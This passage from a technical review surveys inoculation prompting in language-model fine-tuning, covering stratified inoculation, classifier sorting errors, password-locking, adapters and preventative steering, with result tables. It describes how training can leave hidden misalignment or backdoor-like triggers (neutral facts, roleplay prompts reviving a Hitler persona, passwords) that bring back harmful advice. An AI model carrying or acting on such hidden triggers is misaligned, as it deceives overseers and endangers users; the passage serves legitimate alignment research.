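Riché and Warncke argue that inoculation involves more than conditionalization, despite these results. They say that when the method works well, it mainly involves genuine inoculation, which affects the undesired trait more strongly. They also consider the published results sound in direction, even if part of their size has another cause. In their experiments, irrelevant prompts sometimes worked as well as the inoculation prompt, but which traits they suppressed depended on chance.

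*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports them with a similar control. Its strongest inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that elicited the undesired trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did. Part of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was included during testing. If training had only tied misalignment to the prompt, all of it should have returned. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment can persist and appear in response to contextual triggers, so a low rate under ordinary prompts doesn't prove that it is gone.

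Riché and Warncke suggest rephrasing the training prompt to find out how much of a loss in the desired trait comes from the prompt's fixed wording. If the trait recovers when the developer trains with many versions of the prompt, indiscriminate conditionalization was probably part of the cause. The test is imperfect because varied wording may also slow the learning of the selective link between the prompt and the undesired trait, which inoculation needs. They speculate that the two forms of conditionalization may help each other, with the general link to the prompt making the selective one quicker to learn. They say further study is needed to determine how much of the change under rephrasing comes from removing the general link and how much from hindering inoculation.

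## Giving clean and contaminated examples different prompts

Rephrasing the inoculation prompt removes its fixed wording, but every training example still includes a request for the undesired trait, so the model gets no examples of how to answer without a request for capitals. Stratified inoculation, which Dymkiewicz and colleagues proposed in August 2026, supplies these by giving a small set of desired-only examples other prompts, while most of the data keeps the inoculation prompt. Tan and colleagues had already inoculated only half of a dataset, but none of the French answers in their mixture showed the undesired trait, whereas about 19 in 20 French answers here are in capitals.

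### The procedure

1. The developer estimates whether each example shows the undesired trait, for instance with a classifier. An example goes into the desired-only set only if the trait is confidently absent. The developer treats uncertain examples as entangled and can discard any that show only the undesired trait.
2. Every entangled or uncertain example gets the same inoculation prompt. Each desired-only example gets a control prompt from one of four categories.
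3. The developer repeats the desired-only examples until they fill a chosen share of the training run, and drops some entangled examples to keep the total fixed.
4. Fine-tuning runs as usual, and the developer removes all the added prompts afterwards.

The experiments did not test the first step. Each request in the data had two answers, one with the undesired trait and one without, so the researchers already knew which examples showed only the desired behaviour.

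These are prompts from the French set-up:

| Category | Training prompt |
|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | "You write every response in ALL CAPS." |
| Neutral | "Please act as a supportive assistant" |
| Unrelated statement | "Snow leopards are native to the mountain ranges of Central and South Asia" |
| Semantic negation | "Compose every reply using lowercase letters only" |
| Direct negation | An order to reject an instruction, followed by the inoculation prompt itself |

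The neutral and unrelated prompts show the model that it should use French in ordinary conversation. The two kinds of negation show that it should not write in capitals, even when the prompt is about letter case or contains the inoculation prompt word for word.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues use a list of 50 neutral entries, one of which has no system message. A language model wrote 1,000 unrelated statements and 1,000 semantic negations for each set-up. Each set-up has only one wording for direct negation.

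### The mixture

A training run uses about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. The 250 distinct desired-only examples each appear five times, so they make up 1,250 of the total, or 25%. The other 3,750 are distinct entangled examples. Compared with uniform inoculation on the same data, the developer gives up 1,000 entangled examples to make room for the repeats.

The researchers split the 1,250 positions about equally among the four categories, roughly 312 each. They assign the prompts after repeating the examples, so the haiku in normal case can appear once after the sentence about snow leopards and again after the instruction to reject capitals.

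Repeating the desired-only examples also means that more weight updates include them alongside contaminated ones. In the French set-up, each weight update uses eight examples. If the order is random and desired-only examples fill 5% of positions, about two-thirds of updates contain none (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). At 25%, about one in ten contains none (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10).

### Why the contrast should help

The simplified calculation for French, in which b counts only when the inoculation prompt is present, extends to this case. Uniform inoculation sets only one condition on the log-odds:

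a + b = 4.6

Many pairs of values for a and b satisfy it, and how often the model answers in French under ordinary prompts depends only on a. Training on French answers under control prompts adds a second condition, a = 4.6, which makes b = 0. The model then answers in French 99% of the time with or without the inoculation prompt.

For capitals, the answers to control prompts are in normal case. If the target rate of capitals in those answers is 1%, then a = −4.6 and b = 9.2, so the capitals depend entirely on the request.

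Using only one control prompt weakens this argument. That prompt has its own term, c, so the second condition becomes a + c = 4.6. The model can meet both conditions while answering in French only under the two sentences it has seen. With hundreds of control prompts, training mostly changes a and changes each prompt's own term only a little.

### Trait pairs and models

| Desired trait | Undesired trait | Model |
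|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction | Sycophancy | Mistral Small 3.2, 24B |
| French | Capitals | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
| Statements of confidence | Poetic style | Llama 3.1, 8B |
| Historical context | Dangerous extreme-sports advice | Qwen 2.5, 7B |
| Technical terminology | Harmful financial advice | OLMo 2, 32B |
| Conditional decision support | Dangerous medical advice | Llama 3.1, 70B |

The August post covers the first five pairs, and the full article of September 2026 adds the sixth. The post's limitations mention three model families from 7 to 24 billion parameters, but its table has four families and includes the 32-billion-parameter OLMo. The September article lists the same OLMo model, so the table is right. The researchers may have written the sentence about limitations before they added the financial set-up.

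The tested models therefore range from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But each pair of traits was tested on only one model, so these results don't show whether a larger model would do better on the same traits.

In three of the set-ups, the desired trait is a separate passage that a program added to the answer. For example, a self-introduction always comes first, and a statement of confidence always comes last. Such a trait may be easier to separate from the undesired one than writing in French is from writing in capitals, because those two traits both affect every word.

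### Retention and leakage

The first table gives Dymkiewicz and colleagues' scores for the desired trait under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The last column shows scores for the model trained on just the 250 desired-only examples, each repeated about 20 times.

| Desired trait | Uniform inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Full desired-only | 250 desired-only, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
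| Self-introduction | 93.6 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| French | 52.9 | 71.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Statements of confidence | 67.9 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| Historical context | 76.7 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 66.2 |
| Technical terminology | 87.9 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| Conditional decision support | 82.9 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 90.8 |

Stratified inoculation has an average retention of 0.97 (95% interval 0.95 to 0.98), compared with about 0.88 for uniform inoculation, calculated with the same formula. The improvement is clear for French, statements of confidence and decision support. For self-introduction and historical context, the intervals for the difference include zero.

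Technical terminology is the exception, falling by 7.8 points. Part of this may not be a real loss, because the reckless answers seem to teach denser jargon than the prudent ones. Plain training on the entangled financial data gives a score of 89.5, while training on clean data gives only 83.1. Most of the fall brings the model down to the clean-data level, and the last three points take it below that.

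Stratified inoculation also does much better on the undesired trait. Under the ordinary prompt, the normalised undesired-trait score averages 0.045, compared with about 0.45 for uniform inoculation when calculated from the published scores. Leakage falls in every set-up:

| Undesired trait | Uniform inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Full desired-only | 250 desired-only, once | 250 desired-only, repeated |
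|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 23.6 | 25.1 |
| Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 8.3 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 29.1 |
| Financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 16.5 |
| Medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 | 32.1 | 17.1 |

In August, Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported that leakage had dropped to the level of the full desired-only model. Their September results are less favourable, with leakage clearly above that level for sycophancy, capitals, financial advice and medical advice, and clearly below it only for poetic style. In all three harmful-advice set-ups, leakage is worst with prompts built like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice."

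Compared with uniform inoculation, emergent misalignment also falls, from 28.5% to 12.6% in the financial set-up, from 11.0% to 2.1% in the extreme-sports set-up and from 29.3% to 10.6% in the medical set-up. The new rates are slightly lower than those of the full desired-only models, but the intervals for the differences include zero. In the financial set-up, only 415 to 466 of the 1,200 answers per run were coherent enough to count.

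The researchers also compared the general ability of models trained with stratified inoculation and models trained plainly on the same mixed data. Stratified inoculation led to higher scores on mathematics (53.5% against 46.9% on MATH-500) and on a broad knowledge test (46.6% against 37.1% on MMLU-Pro). Instruction following did not clearly differ on average, although it dropped by 8.4 percentage points in the sycophancy set-up. The researchers did not make the same comparison with uniform inoculation, so the gains may come from inoculation itself or the extra clean examples rather than the control prompts.

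### What the entangled examples add

Discarding the other data and training for a single pass on 250 desired-only examples works badly. Stratified inoculation scores higher for the desired trait in all six set-ups, and the difference is clear in five.

Repeating the 250 examples to match the length of the full run is a much stronger alternative. Its average retention is 0.91, which is 0.06 below stratified inoculation (interval 0.04 to 0.08). But that gap comes entirely from two traits, historical context and technical terminology. On the other four, the model trained on repeated examples does as well or slightly better. It also has lower leakage in every set-up, though the difference for sycophancy is tiny.

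One of those two is the financial set-up, where the model trained on repeated data often produced unusable text. This is a drawback of repeating a small dataset 20 times, but a shorter run might have avoided it. The researchers tried only one pass and about 20 passes. Stratified inoculation shows each desired-only example only five times, so a five-pass run without entangled data would be an informative comparison.

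Keeping the entangled examples helps most with historical context, where the score is 83.0 with them and 66.2 without. This is probably because the trait needs varied content. A model that can already write French only has to learn when to use it, and 250 examples are enough for that. Supplying a relevant fact about the history of freediving or climbing is harder to learn from a few examples, and the entangled answers contain thousands of such facts. No experiment has tested this explanation.

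One pass through the 250 examples produced less emergent misalignment than stratified inoculation in the financial set-up (4.0% against 12.6%), but more in the extreme-sports set-up (6.3% against 2.1%).

The entangled examples are probably more useful when desired-only data is even scarcer. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also ran stratified inoculation with just 50 distinct examples, but they did not report results for a model trained on those 50 alone.

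Another experiment shows how little the entangled examples do for ordinary use when the control examples point the other way. In the French set-up, 90% of the training examples were French answers in capitals under the inoculation prompt. The researchers varied the remaining 10%, which had control prompts:

| Answers under control prompts | French under an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|
| French, from the same source (Alpaca) | 68.8 |
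| French, from general conversations (UltraChat) | 61.4 |
| French, from school mathematics (GSM8K) | 63.5 |
| Neither French nor capitals, Alpaca | 2.1 |
| Neither French nor capitals, UltraChat | 2.3 |

The untrained model scored 2.1 in this test, so the model trained with neutral answers under the control prompts did not learn to answer ordinary prompts in French, even though nine in ten of its training answers were in French. Uniform inoculation on purely entangled data had given a score of 53.3. The neutral answers teach the model to answer ordinary prompts in ordinary English.

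A developer without desired-only examples therefore cannot use harmless general conversations instead, because these would prevent the capitals but also remove the French. The desired-only examples can, however, come from a different source than the rest of the data. French mathematics answers worked nearly as well as French answers to Alpaca requests.

### Which part of the method does what

Stratified inoculation changes both the prompts on the desired-only examples and the number of times those examples appear. To separate the two effects, Dymkiewicz and colleagues first change only the prompts. All three methods in the next table use the same data, with each desired-only example appearing once. Depending on the method, those examples have the inoculation prompt, the single prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", or diverse prompts from the four categories.

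| Desired trait | Score: uniform | Score: one neutral prompt | Score: diverse prompts | Leakage: uniform | Leakage: one neutral prompt | Leakage: diverse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction | 90.5 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| French | 52.9 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 |
| Statements of confidence | 70.9 | 79.6 | 78.4 | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Historical context | 78.7 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 |
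| Technical terminology | 88.2 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 |
| Conditional decision support | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 |

Using one neutral prompt on 5% of the data recovers most of the French lost under uniform inoculation. The score rises by 11.9 points, out of a 14.2-point gap between uniform inoculation and the full desired-only model. Self-introduction and statements of confidence also improve. The three harmful-advice set-ups do not, but uniform inoculation had reduced their desired trait only slightly.

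The test favours the single neutral prompt, because the researchers measure the desired trait under the same sentence they used in training. In the simplified calculation, this score reflects a + c, which training sets directly, while the score for French could be lower under any other prompt. Diverse prompts reach about the same score although very few of their training examples contain that sentence, so their result is better evidence that the model shows the desired trait across prompts in general.

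The diverse prompts mainly reduce leakage. In the French set-up, they cut it by two-thirds, while one neutral prompt barely changes it. In August, Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a similar average reduction for kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. For poetic style, however, both kinds of control prompt gave more leakage than uniform inoculation until the researchers added repetition. For medical advice, diversity made no clear difference.

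Averaging the six set-ups shows roughly how much each step contributes. Leakage is about 53 under uniform inoculation, 43 with one neutral prompt, 35 with diverse prompts and 22 with the full method, which adds repetition.

The researchers also left out each category of control prompt in turn and gave its share to the other three. Average leakage rose by 2.0 points without direct negations and by 1.5 points without semantic negations. Leaving out the neutral prompts or the unrelated statements had no clear effect. The differences are small, so the exact mix of categories seems to matter less than having several.

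Repetition explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers repeated the desired-only examples just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on them, average retention and leakage both improved over standard uniform inoculation. Changing the prompts on those examples improved both further.

It is less clear how repetition affects retention. In August, Dymkiewicz and colleagues concluded that repeating examples mainly reduces leakage, and that a developer needs more distinct examples to keep more of the desired trait. Paired comparisons in the September article partly revise this conclusion. The changes below are on a scale where 100 is full retention, and "share" means the proportion of the training run made up of desired-only examples.

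| Comparison | Change in retention | Change in leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 examples: 50% share instead of 1% | +6.3 | −25.2 |
| 250 examples: 50% share instead of 5% | +2.5 | −12.7 |
| 50 examples: 50% share instead of 25% | +1.2 (unclear) | +0.5 (unclear) |
| 250 examples: 50% share instead of 25% | −0.9 (unclear) | +2.3 |
| 25% share: 250 repeated examples instead of 1,250 distinct ones | −1.5 (unclear) | −1.8 |
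| 250 examples at 25% share instead of 2,500 distinct ones at 50% | −2.7 | −0.5 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the 95% interval includes zero. Repeating examples improves retention compared with using each one once, most of all when there are only 50. But repeating them beyond a share of 25% brings no clear benefit, and with 250 examples it increases leakage, partly because leakage rises markedly in the financial set-up.

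More distinct examples probably help too, but the last row, which shows a clear gain, also has twice the share of desired-only data. At an equal share, five times as many distinct examples gave an improvement too small to distinguish from none. A developer with 250 good examples therefore has little reason to delay training to collect another thousand, at least for traits like these.

### When half the data is clean

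An independent researcher tested a simpler form of the idea in April 2026, before stratified inoculation appeared. All the training answers showed a desired trait, either writing in capitals or citing sources. Half also showed an undesired trait, which was harmful intent, made-up information or sycophancy. The experiments covered all six pairs of traits, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Uniform inoculation put the prompt "You are a malicious evil assistant." on every example. Selective inoculation put it only on the contaminated half and left the rest under Qwen's default system prompt. It used no repetition and did not vary the control prompt.

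When capitals were the desired trait, selective inoculation kept more of them than uniform inoculation did and suppressed the undesired trait about equally well. It was also as effective at limiting side effects, such as the increase in sycophancy after training on harmful answers. When citing sources was the desired trait, the two versions hardly differed. The researcher suggests that uniform inoculation reduces citations less because they are more independent of the undesired traits. Made-up information stayed common in all the experiments with citations, possibly because the language model that added the sources had invented some of them.

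The clean half had the same system prompt in training and at test, which favours the selective version. Riché and Warncke had found that traits can become tied to a fixed prompt, so the researcher ran a further check on one pair, harmful intent and capitals. The researcher replaced the inoculation prompt with a statement that bananas are berries, and also tested all the models under "You are a helpful assistant." The banana prompt had seemed to suppress harmful intent under the default prompt, but did so less under the new one. The real inoculation prompt still worked, though the model used capitals less. Some of the retention in the main results therefore depended on testing under a familiar prompt, a weakness that diverse control prompts are meant to address.

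With one training run per method and 20 test questions per trait, these experiments can show only large differences. Unlike the later study, they include an attempt to find the contaminated examples without knowing the undesired trait in advance. One approach used GPT-4.1-mini to flag suspicious answers. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and flagged an answer if at least three of the answer's ten most unusual features had no innocent explanation.

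Inoculating only the examples flagged by the autoencoder suppressed the undesired trait in the data about as well as inoculating every example. But in some cases it failed to stop training from increasing other undesired traits that the data did not show directly. The generated prompts described the most prominent problem in the data and left out these side effects.

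## Sorting errors and the trigger that remains

Stratified inoculation requires sorting the examples first, and any classifier will put some in the wrong group. The much more damaging error is a missed example, where an entangled example goes into the desired-only set and a French answer in capitals follows a sentence about snow leopards. The other is a needlessly inoculated example, where a desired-only example gets the inoculation prompt and a French answer in normal case follows a request for capitals.

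### Why the errors have different effects

The simplified calculation suggests a reason. In it, *a* is the log-odds of a trait under ordinary prompts, and *a + b* is the log-odds under the inoculation prompt. With perfect sorting, the log-odds for capitals are −4.6 under ordinary prompts and 4.6 under the inoculation prompt, or probabilities of 1% and 99%.

If a fifth of the answers under control prompts are in capitals, training raises a to −1.4, and the model uses capitals in a fifth of its ordinary answers. If instead a fifth of the answers under the inoculation prompt are in normal case, a + b falls to 1.4. The model then obeys the request for capitals 80% of the time, but a stays at −4.6 and ordinary answers don't change. Neither error affects French, because every answer in both groups is in French.

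### The error sweep

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested both errors using the paired answers in their six set-ups. They kept the requests, prompts and sizes of the two groups fixed and swapped only the responses. To simulate missed examples, they replaced some of the desired-only answers under control prompts with the entangled versions. To simulate needless inoculation, they replaced some of the entangled answers under the inoculation prompt with the desired-only versions.

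Leakage rose as the share of missed examples grew. In August, with five set-ups, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found that the undesired trait became more common under a neutral prompt. They warn that missed examples can erase the method's advantage. Needless inoculation had little effect on leakage, on the undesired trait under a neutral prompt or on the desired trait. With both errors present, the results mostly followed the pattern for missed examples.

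The difference in group size doesn't explain the asymmetry. The researchers calculate each error rate within its own group, so a 10% error rate changes 375 of the 3,750 inoculated answers but only 125 of the 1,250 desired-only ones. Needless inoculation does less harm even though it changes three times as many answers. According to the September article, a different split between the groups might change how harmful each error is relative to the other.

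The swaps also leave out the main drawback of needless inoculation, which is that the desired-only set loses every example a real classifier wrongly inoculates. In the test, that set stayed the same size, and the inoculated group gained desired-only answers that a developer would not have. At the highest rate, half of the inoculated answers (1,875) were desired-only, while the developer in this scenario has only 250 such examples. The sweep is therefore good evidence that desired-only answers do no harm under the inoculation prompt, but it doesn't measure the effect of having fewer of them under control prompts.

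### When in doubt, inoculate

Because of this asymmetry, uncertain examples should get the inoculation prompt. This rule matters most when desired-only examples are rare, because even a small share of the entangled examples, if misclassified, can then make up much of the desired-only set. The next table shows how two hypothetical classifiers would sort 5,000 examples, of which 250 are desired-only.

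| | Lenient classifier | Strict classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Desired-only examples accepted | 200 of 250 (80%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
| Entangled examples accepted by mistake | 48 of 4,750 (1%) | 5 of 4,750 (0.1%) |
| Entangled share of the "desired-only" set | 19% | 4% |
| Repetitions needed to fill 1,250 places | 5 | 10 |

The lenient classifier misclassifies only 1% of entangled examples, yet 19% of its desired-only set is entangled. Because of repetition, the model trains on each of those mistakes five times. A developer reading the error sweep should compare it with the 19% of the set that is entangled, not with the classifier's 1% error rate.

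The strict classifier gives a much cleaner set but discards half of the good examples. Fewer distinct examples probably matter little for French but more for a trait that needs varied content, such as historical context. If the classifier isn't confident about any example, every example gets the inoculation prompt, which is the same as uniform inoculation. The rule therefore protects against the undesired trait at some risk to the desired one, a trade-off that makes more sense for dangerous medical advice than for capitals.

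### Errors that follow a pattern

The errors in the sweep were random, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that a real classifier may make systematic ones, such as missing subtle cases or misjudging one subject area. Their data also contained few borderline cases. In five of the six set-ups, they kept a pair only if judges scored the undesired trait at least 0.5 out of 1 in the entangled answer (0.7 for harmful advice) and at most 0.3 in the desired-only one. So the sweep swapped clear examples, whereas a classifier is most likely to miss mild ones. A mildly reckless answer probably teaches less recklessness than a blatant one, but nobody has measured this.

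Sorting errors could be harder to notice if they are concentrated in one subject. An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* suggests how, although it involved neither sorting nor inoculation. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. None were misaligned when the user mentioned a road trip instead.

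If a classifier missed reckless advice only in answers about diving, the desired-only set would have a similar structure. The model might then behave well on most ordinary prompts but badly on questions about diving, and an average over all questions would largely hide the problem. A developer could look for such errors by checking a sample of the desired-only set from each subject and testing the finished model on each subject separately.

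### The undesired trait on request

Even with perfect sorting, the inoculation prompt can still elicit the undesired trait after stratified inoculation. The training data contain thousands of examples of the trait under that prompt, and the method aims only to stop the trait from appearing without it. This is harmless if the trait is writing in capitals, which most models will do on request anyway. It is more concerning if the trait is giving dangerous advice and users can write their own system prompts.

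How much danger the training adds depends on what the untrained model does under the same prompt. Kwon and colleagues inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models against five kinds of harmful advice with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." On average, the models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. The increase may be hidden misalignment coming back, or the models may be following a prompt that openly asks for malice.

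In August 2026, an independent researcher ran the comparison on the 14-billion-parameter version after training it on bad medical advice. Under the malicious prompt, the inoculated model gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time and the untrained model 39.7%, so in this case inoculation had not made the prompt more dangerous.

The result is different when the inoculation prompt is innocent, because training can turn the prompt into a trigger for the undesired behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of responses. After inoculation, most of the models did so at most 1% of the time without a system prompt, but almost always did so under the inoculation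 prompt.

### Prompts that merely resemble it

Other prompts can also bring the trait back. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could revive misalignment in a model inoculated against it during training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* reports the same effect for prompts unrelated to code, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not cause misalignment in the untrained model or in one trained on secure code.

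In the Hitler experiment, the prompts that triggered the persona included "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied widely between training runs. When asked to be funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others claimed it in 90% of responses. A test of one trained model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the data and the prompt stay the same. With a different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, only very similar prompts triggered the persona.

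Developers can't reliably predict which prompts will revive the trait by reading them. For misalignment in their smaller model, Kwon and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.67 between a prompt's textual similarity to the inoculation prompt and how strongly it revived the trait, compared with 0.89 for similarity in the model's internal state. A developer could use internal similarity to choose which prompts to test first.

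Misalignment can also depend on which model wrote the training answers. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. Under the exact inoculation prompt, misalignment was 11.6% after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. After training on its own answers, GPT-4.1 also showed no misalignment under a similar harmless prompt or an opposite one. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers lowered misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. None of these experiments measured a separate desired trait, so they don't show whether such training data would also preserve one.

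Stratified inoculation, with its negated control prompts, makes such triggers weaker but does not eliminate them.

### When a neutral sentence becomes the trigger

The independent researcher's main claim is about irrelevant prompts like those Riché and Warncke used for comparison. One model was trained on bad medical advice with neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all," as system prompts. When tested without a system prompt on eight questions, it gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time. With one of the training facts as the system prompt, the rate was 22.6%, compared with 0.2% for the untrained model.

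Facts that the model had never seen in training also triggered misaligned answers. With "The Sahara desert was once entirely green." in the prompt, 23.8% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the untrained model's. The researcher concludes that a neutral prompt can install a backdoor that almost any factual statement might trigger. This would matter in practice because real system prompts often contain facts such as the date or a product description. An instruction to use complete sentences did not trigger the backdoor, which suggests that the model responds to statements of fact, but this evidence comes from a single instruction.

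Stratified inoculation also uses unrelated facts, including the one about snow leopards, but pairs them with different answers. In the August experiment the facts came with bad advice, so the model learned to give bad advice after a factual statement. In stratified inoculation they come with desired-only answers, which teach the model that a factual statement is no reason to show the undesired trait. The experiment is therefore a reason to avoid putting neutral prompts on entangled examples, but it doesn't count against using control prompts on clean ones.

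The August experiment does add to the concern about missed examples. About a quarter of the places in the desired-only group have an unrelated fact as their prompt, so some missed examples would pair harmful advice with a neutral fact, as in that experiment. The correct answers around them would work against such a trigger, and nobody has tested how many missed examples it would take to create one. The experiment also covered only one model and one dataset.

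The same models show that a low score under an ordinary prompt doesn't mean training failed to teach a narrow behaviour, because the behaviour can return with the training prompt. A judge rated, from 0 to 1, how closely their answers to new medical questions matched the bad advice in the training data. The model trained without a prompt scored 0.765. The model trained with the malicious prompt scored 0.048 under ordinary conditions and 0.787 with that prompt restored. The malicious prompt's request may explain part of this rise, but the neutral-fact model's score also rose, from 0.473 to 0.772, and its prompt requested nothing.

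### Dilution

A developer may want the undesired trait to stay hidden even when a user requests it. One option is dilution, in which the developer deliberately makes the harmless sorting error by adding the inoculation prompt to some answers that show only the desired behaviour.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the entangled answers under the inoculation prompt. On average, the undesired trait under that prompt fell roughly in proportion to the share replaced, as the simplified calculation predicts, so replacing half removed about half of the trait. The desired trait stayed strong, and the undesired trait stayed low on average under other prompts, though this varied between set-ups.

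Dilution makes the trigger less reliable but doesn't disable it, since a user can ask again. The replacements in the test also came from the paired data. A developer with only 250 desired-only examples would have to repeat them many times to reach the same dilution, and the researchers did not test this.

In a related experiment from August, Dymkiewicz and colleagues added rephrased versions of the inoculation prompt to some examples that showed only the desired trait. This sharply reduced the undesired trait when the model received new requests for it, but not when it received the exact inoculation prompt.

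### Password-locking

Password-locking ties the undesired trait to an extra word that ordinary users don't know. The inoculation prompt on entangled examples ends with a clause that requests the trait only when a password is present. The main experiments used the password "dziew", which is a single token for every tested model and did not appear elsewhere in the data.

In the August recipe, 30% of the desired-only examples have the inoculation prompt and the other 70% have control prompts. In each group, three-quarters include a wrong password and the rest have no password. So the model is trained on many requests for the undesired trait without the correct password, always followed by a desired-only answer.

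The researchers tried nine wrong passwords and three altered forms of the correct one. In all six set-ups, even the most effective of these brought out much less of the undesired trait than the correct password did. Under an ordinary prompt, the models trained with a password showed the desired trait about as strongly as matched models trained on the same examples without the password clauses, so adding a password seems to do little to weaken the desired trait.

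A developer could remove the password from users' messages before they reach the model. The lock is imperfect, though, because in some set-ups the correct password brought out part of the undesired trait even under a neutral prompt. The researchers also did not systematically search for other prompts that might bypass it.

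## Inducing the undesired trait without a prompt

An inoculation prompt can become a trigger for the undesired trait because users can write prompts too. A developer can instead induce the trait inside the network during training, using extra weights or an added activation, and then remove whatever induced it, which users can't restore with a prompt. This can also work when prompting doesn't elicit the trait. But it doesn't automatically protect the desired trait, and variants that preserve more of the desired trait generally suppress less of the undesired one.

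### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. For capitalised French, the procedure is:

1. The developer trains one adapter on answers that are in capitals but not in French. This is the inoculation adapter.
2. The developer attaches the inoculation adapter to the original model and freezes it, then adds a second, untrained adapter, the task adapter. Only the task adapter learns from the capitalised French answers.
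3. The developer discards the inoculation adapter and deploys the model with the task adapter alone.

Let W be one of the original weight matrices in a layer of the model. In step 2, the layer uses W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, where B₁A₁ is the frozen inoculation adapter and B₂A₂ is the task adapter. After step 3, it uses W + B₂A₂.

As with a prompt, the model already writes in capitals while the inoculation adapter is attached, so the task adapter mainly has to learn the French. Attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of training in most of the researchers' set-ups.

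Step 1 requires examples of the undesired trait without the desired one, which can come from a different source than the task data. In six set-ups, Riché and colleagues compared inoculation adapters trained on the same requests as the task adapter with ones trained on unrelated requests, and using the same requests did not suppress the undesired trait significantly better. A developer could therefore train one adapter for capitals and reuse it with other datasets. But if the undesired trait is harmful, the developer first has to produce thousands of harmful answers.

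### Adding gates

The plain inoculation adapter runs at full strength on every token, whether or not it helps to predict the answer. Two variants add gates, small trainable components that turn the adapter down where it is less useful. For a token with internal state x, a gate computes

g(x) = σ(Vx + c)

where V and c are trainable and σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. An adapter of rank 32 passes its signal through 32 channels, and g(x) contains one factor for each channel. The output of the gated inoculation adapter is

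B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x)

where ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. All the factors start at 0.5. The gates learn from the task data at 30 times the learning rate of the task adapter, because they need to learn faster than it does. Otherwise the task adapter could pick up the undesired trait before the gates had opened.

The complementary-gated variant also turns the task adapter down wherever it turns the inoculation adapter up. Their combined output is

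B₁(g(x) ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g(x)) ⊙ A₂x)

The task adapter contributes less on tokens where the inoculation adapter is strong, so it has less opportunity to learn the undesired trait. The developer removes the gates together with the inoculation adapter, and the task adapter then runs at full strength everywhere. A channel that a gate had halved during training now contributes twice as much, which could strengthen both traits in the finished model. The experiments did not isolate this effect.

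### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. To find a vector for capitals, a developer collects answers that the model writes when asked for capitals and when asked for normal case. The vector v is the average activation over the first set minus the average over the second. During fine-tuning, the activation h at a chosen layer becomes

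h + αv

where α is the strength of the steering. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes preventative steering as a variant of inoculation prompting, but Grant and colleagues found a difference when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on malicious advice. Inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on the training answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while steering at a strength of 2 raised it to 3.97 and still suppressed malice. The vector pushes the activations further towards malice than fitting the data requires, so training pushes them back. Steering therefore can't work only by making the trait less surprising.

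This steering can be useful when the model already shows the undesired trait before fine-tuning. In a highly malicious model, further training with steering left malice 61 points lower than further training without it. Using a bank of three inoculation prompts instead, one drawn at random for each example, made a difference of less than one point.

Grant and colleagues also wrote the malicious advice in capital letters to test whether each method would preserve this harmless trait. They varied the steering strength and the size of the prompt bank, since larger banks inoculate less strongly.

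| Training method | Malice (0–100) | Capitals (% of letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| One inoculation prompt | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Bank of 3 prompts | 32.7 | 50.1 |
| Bank of 10 prompts | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
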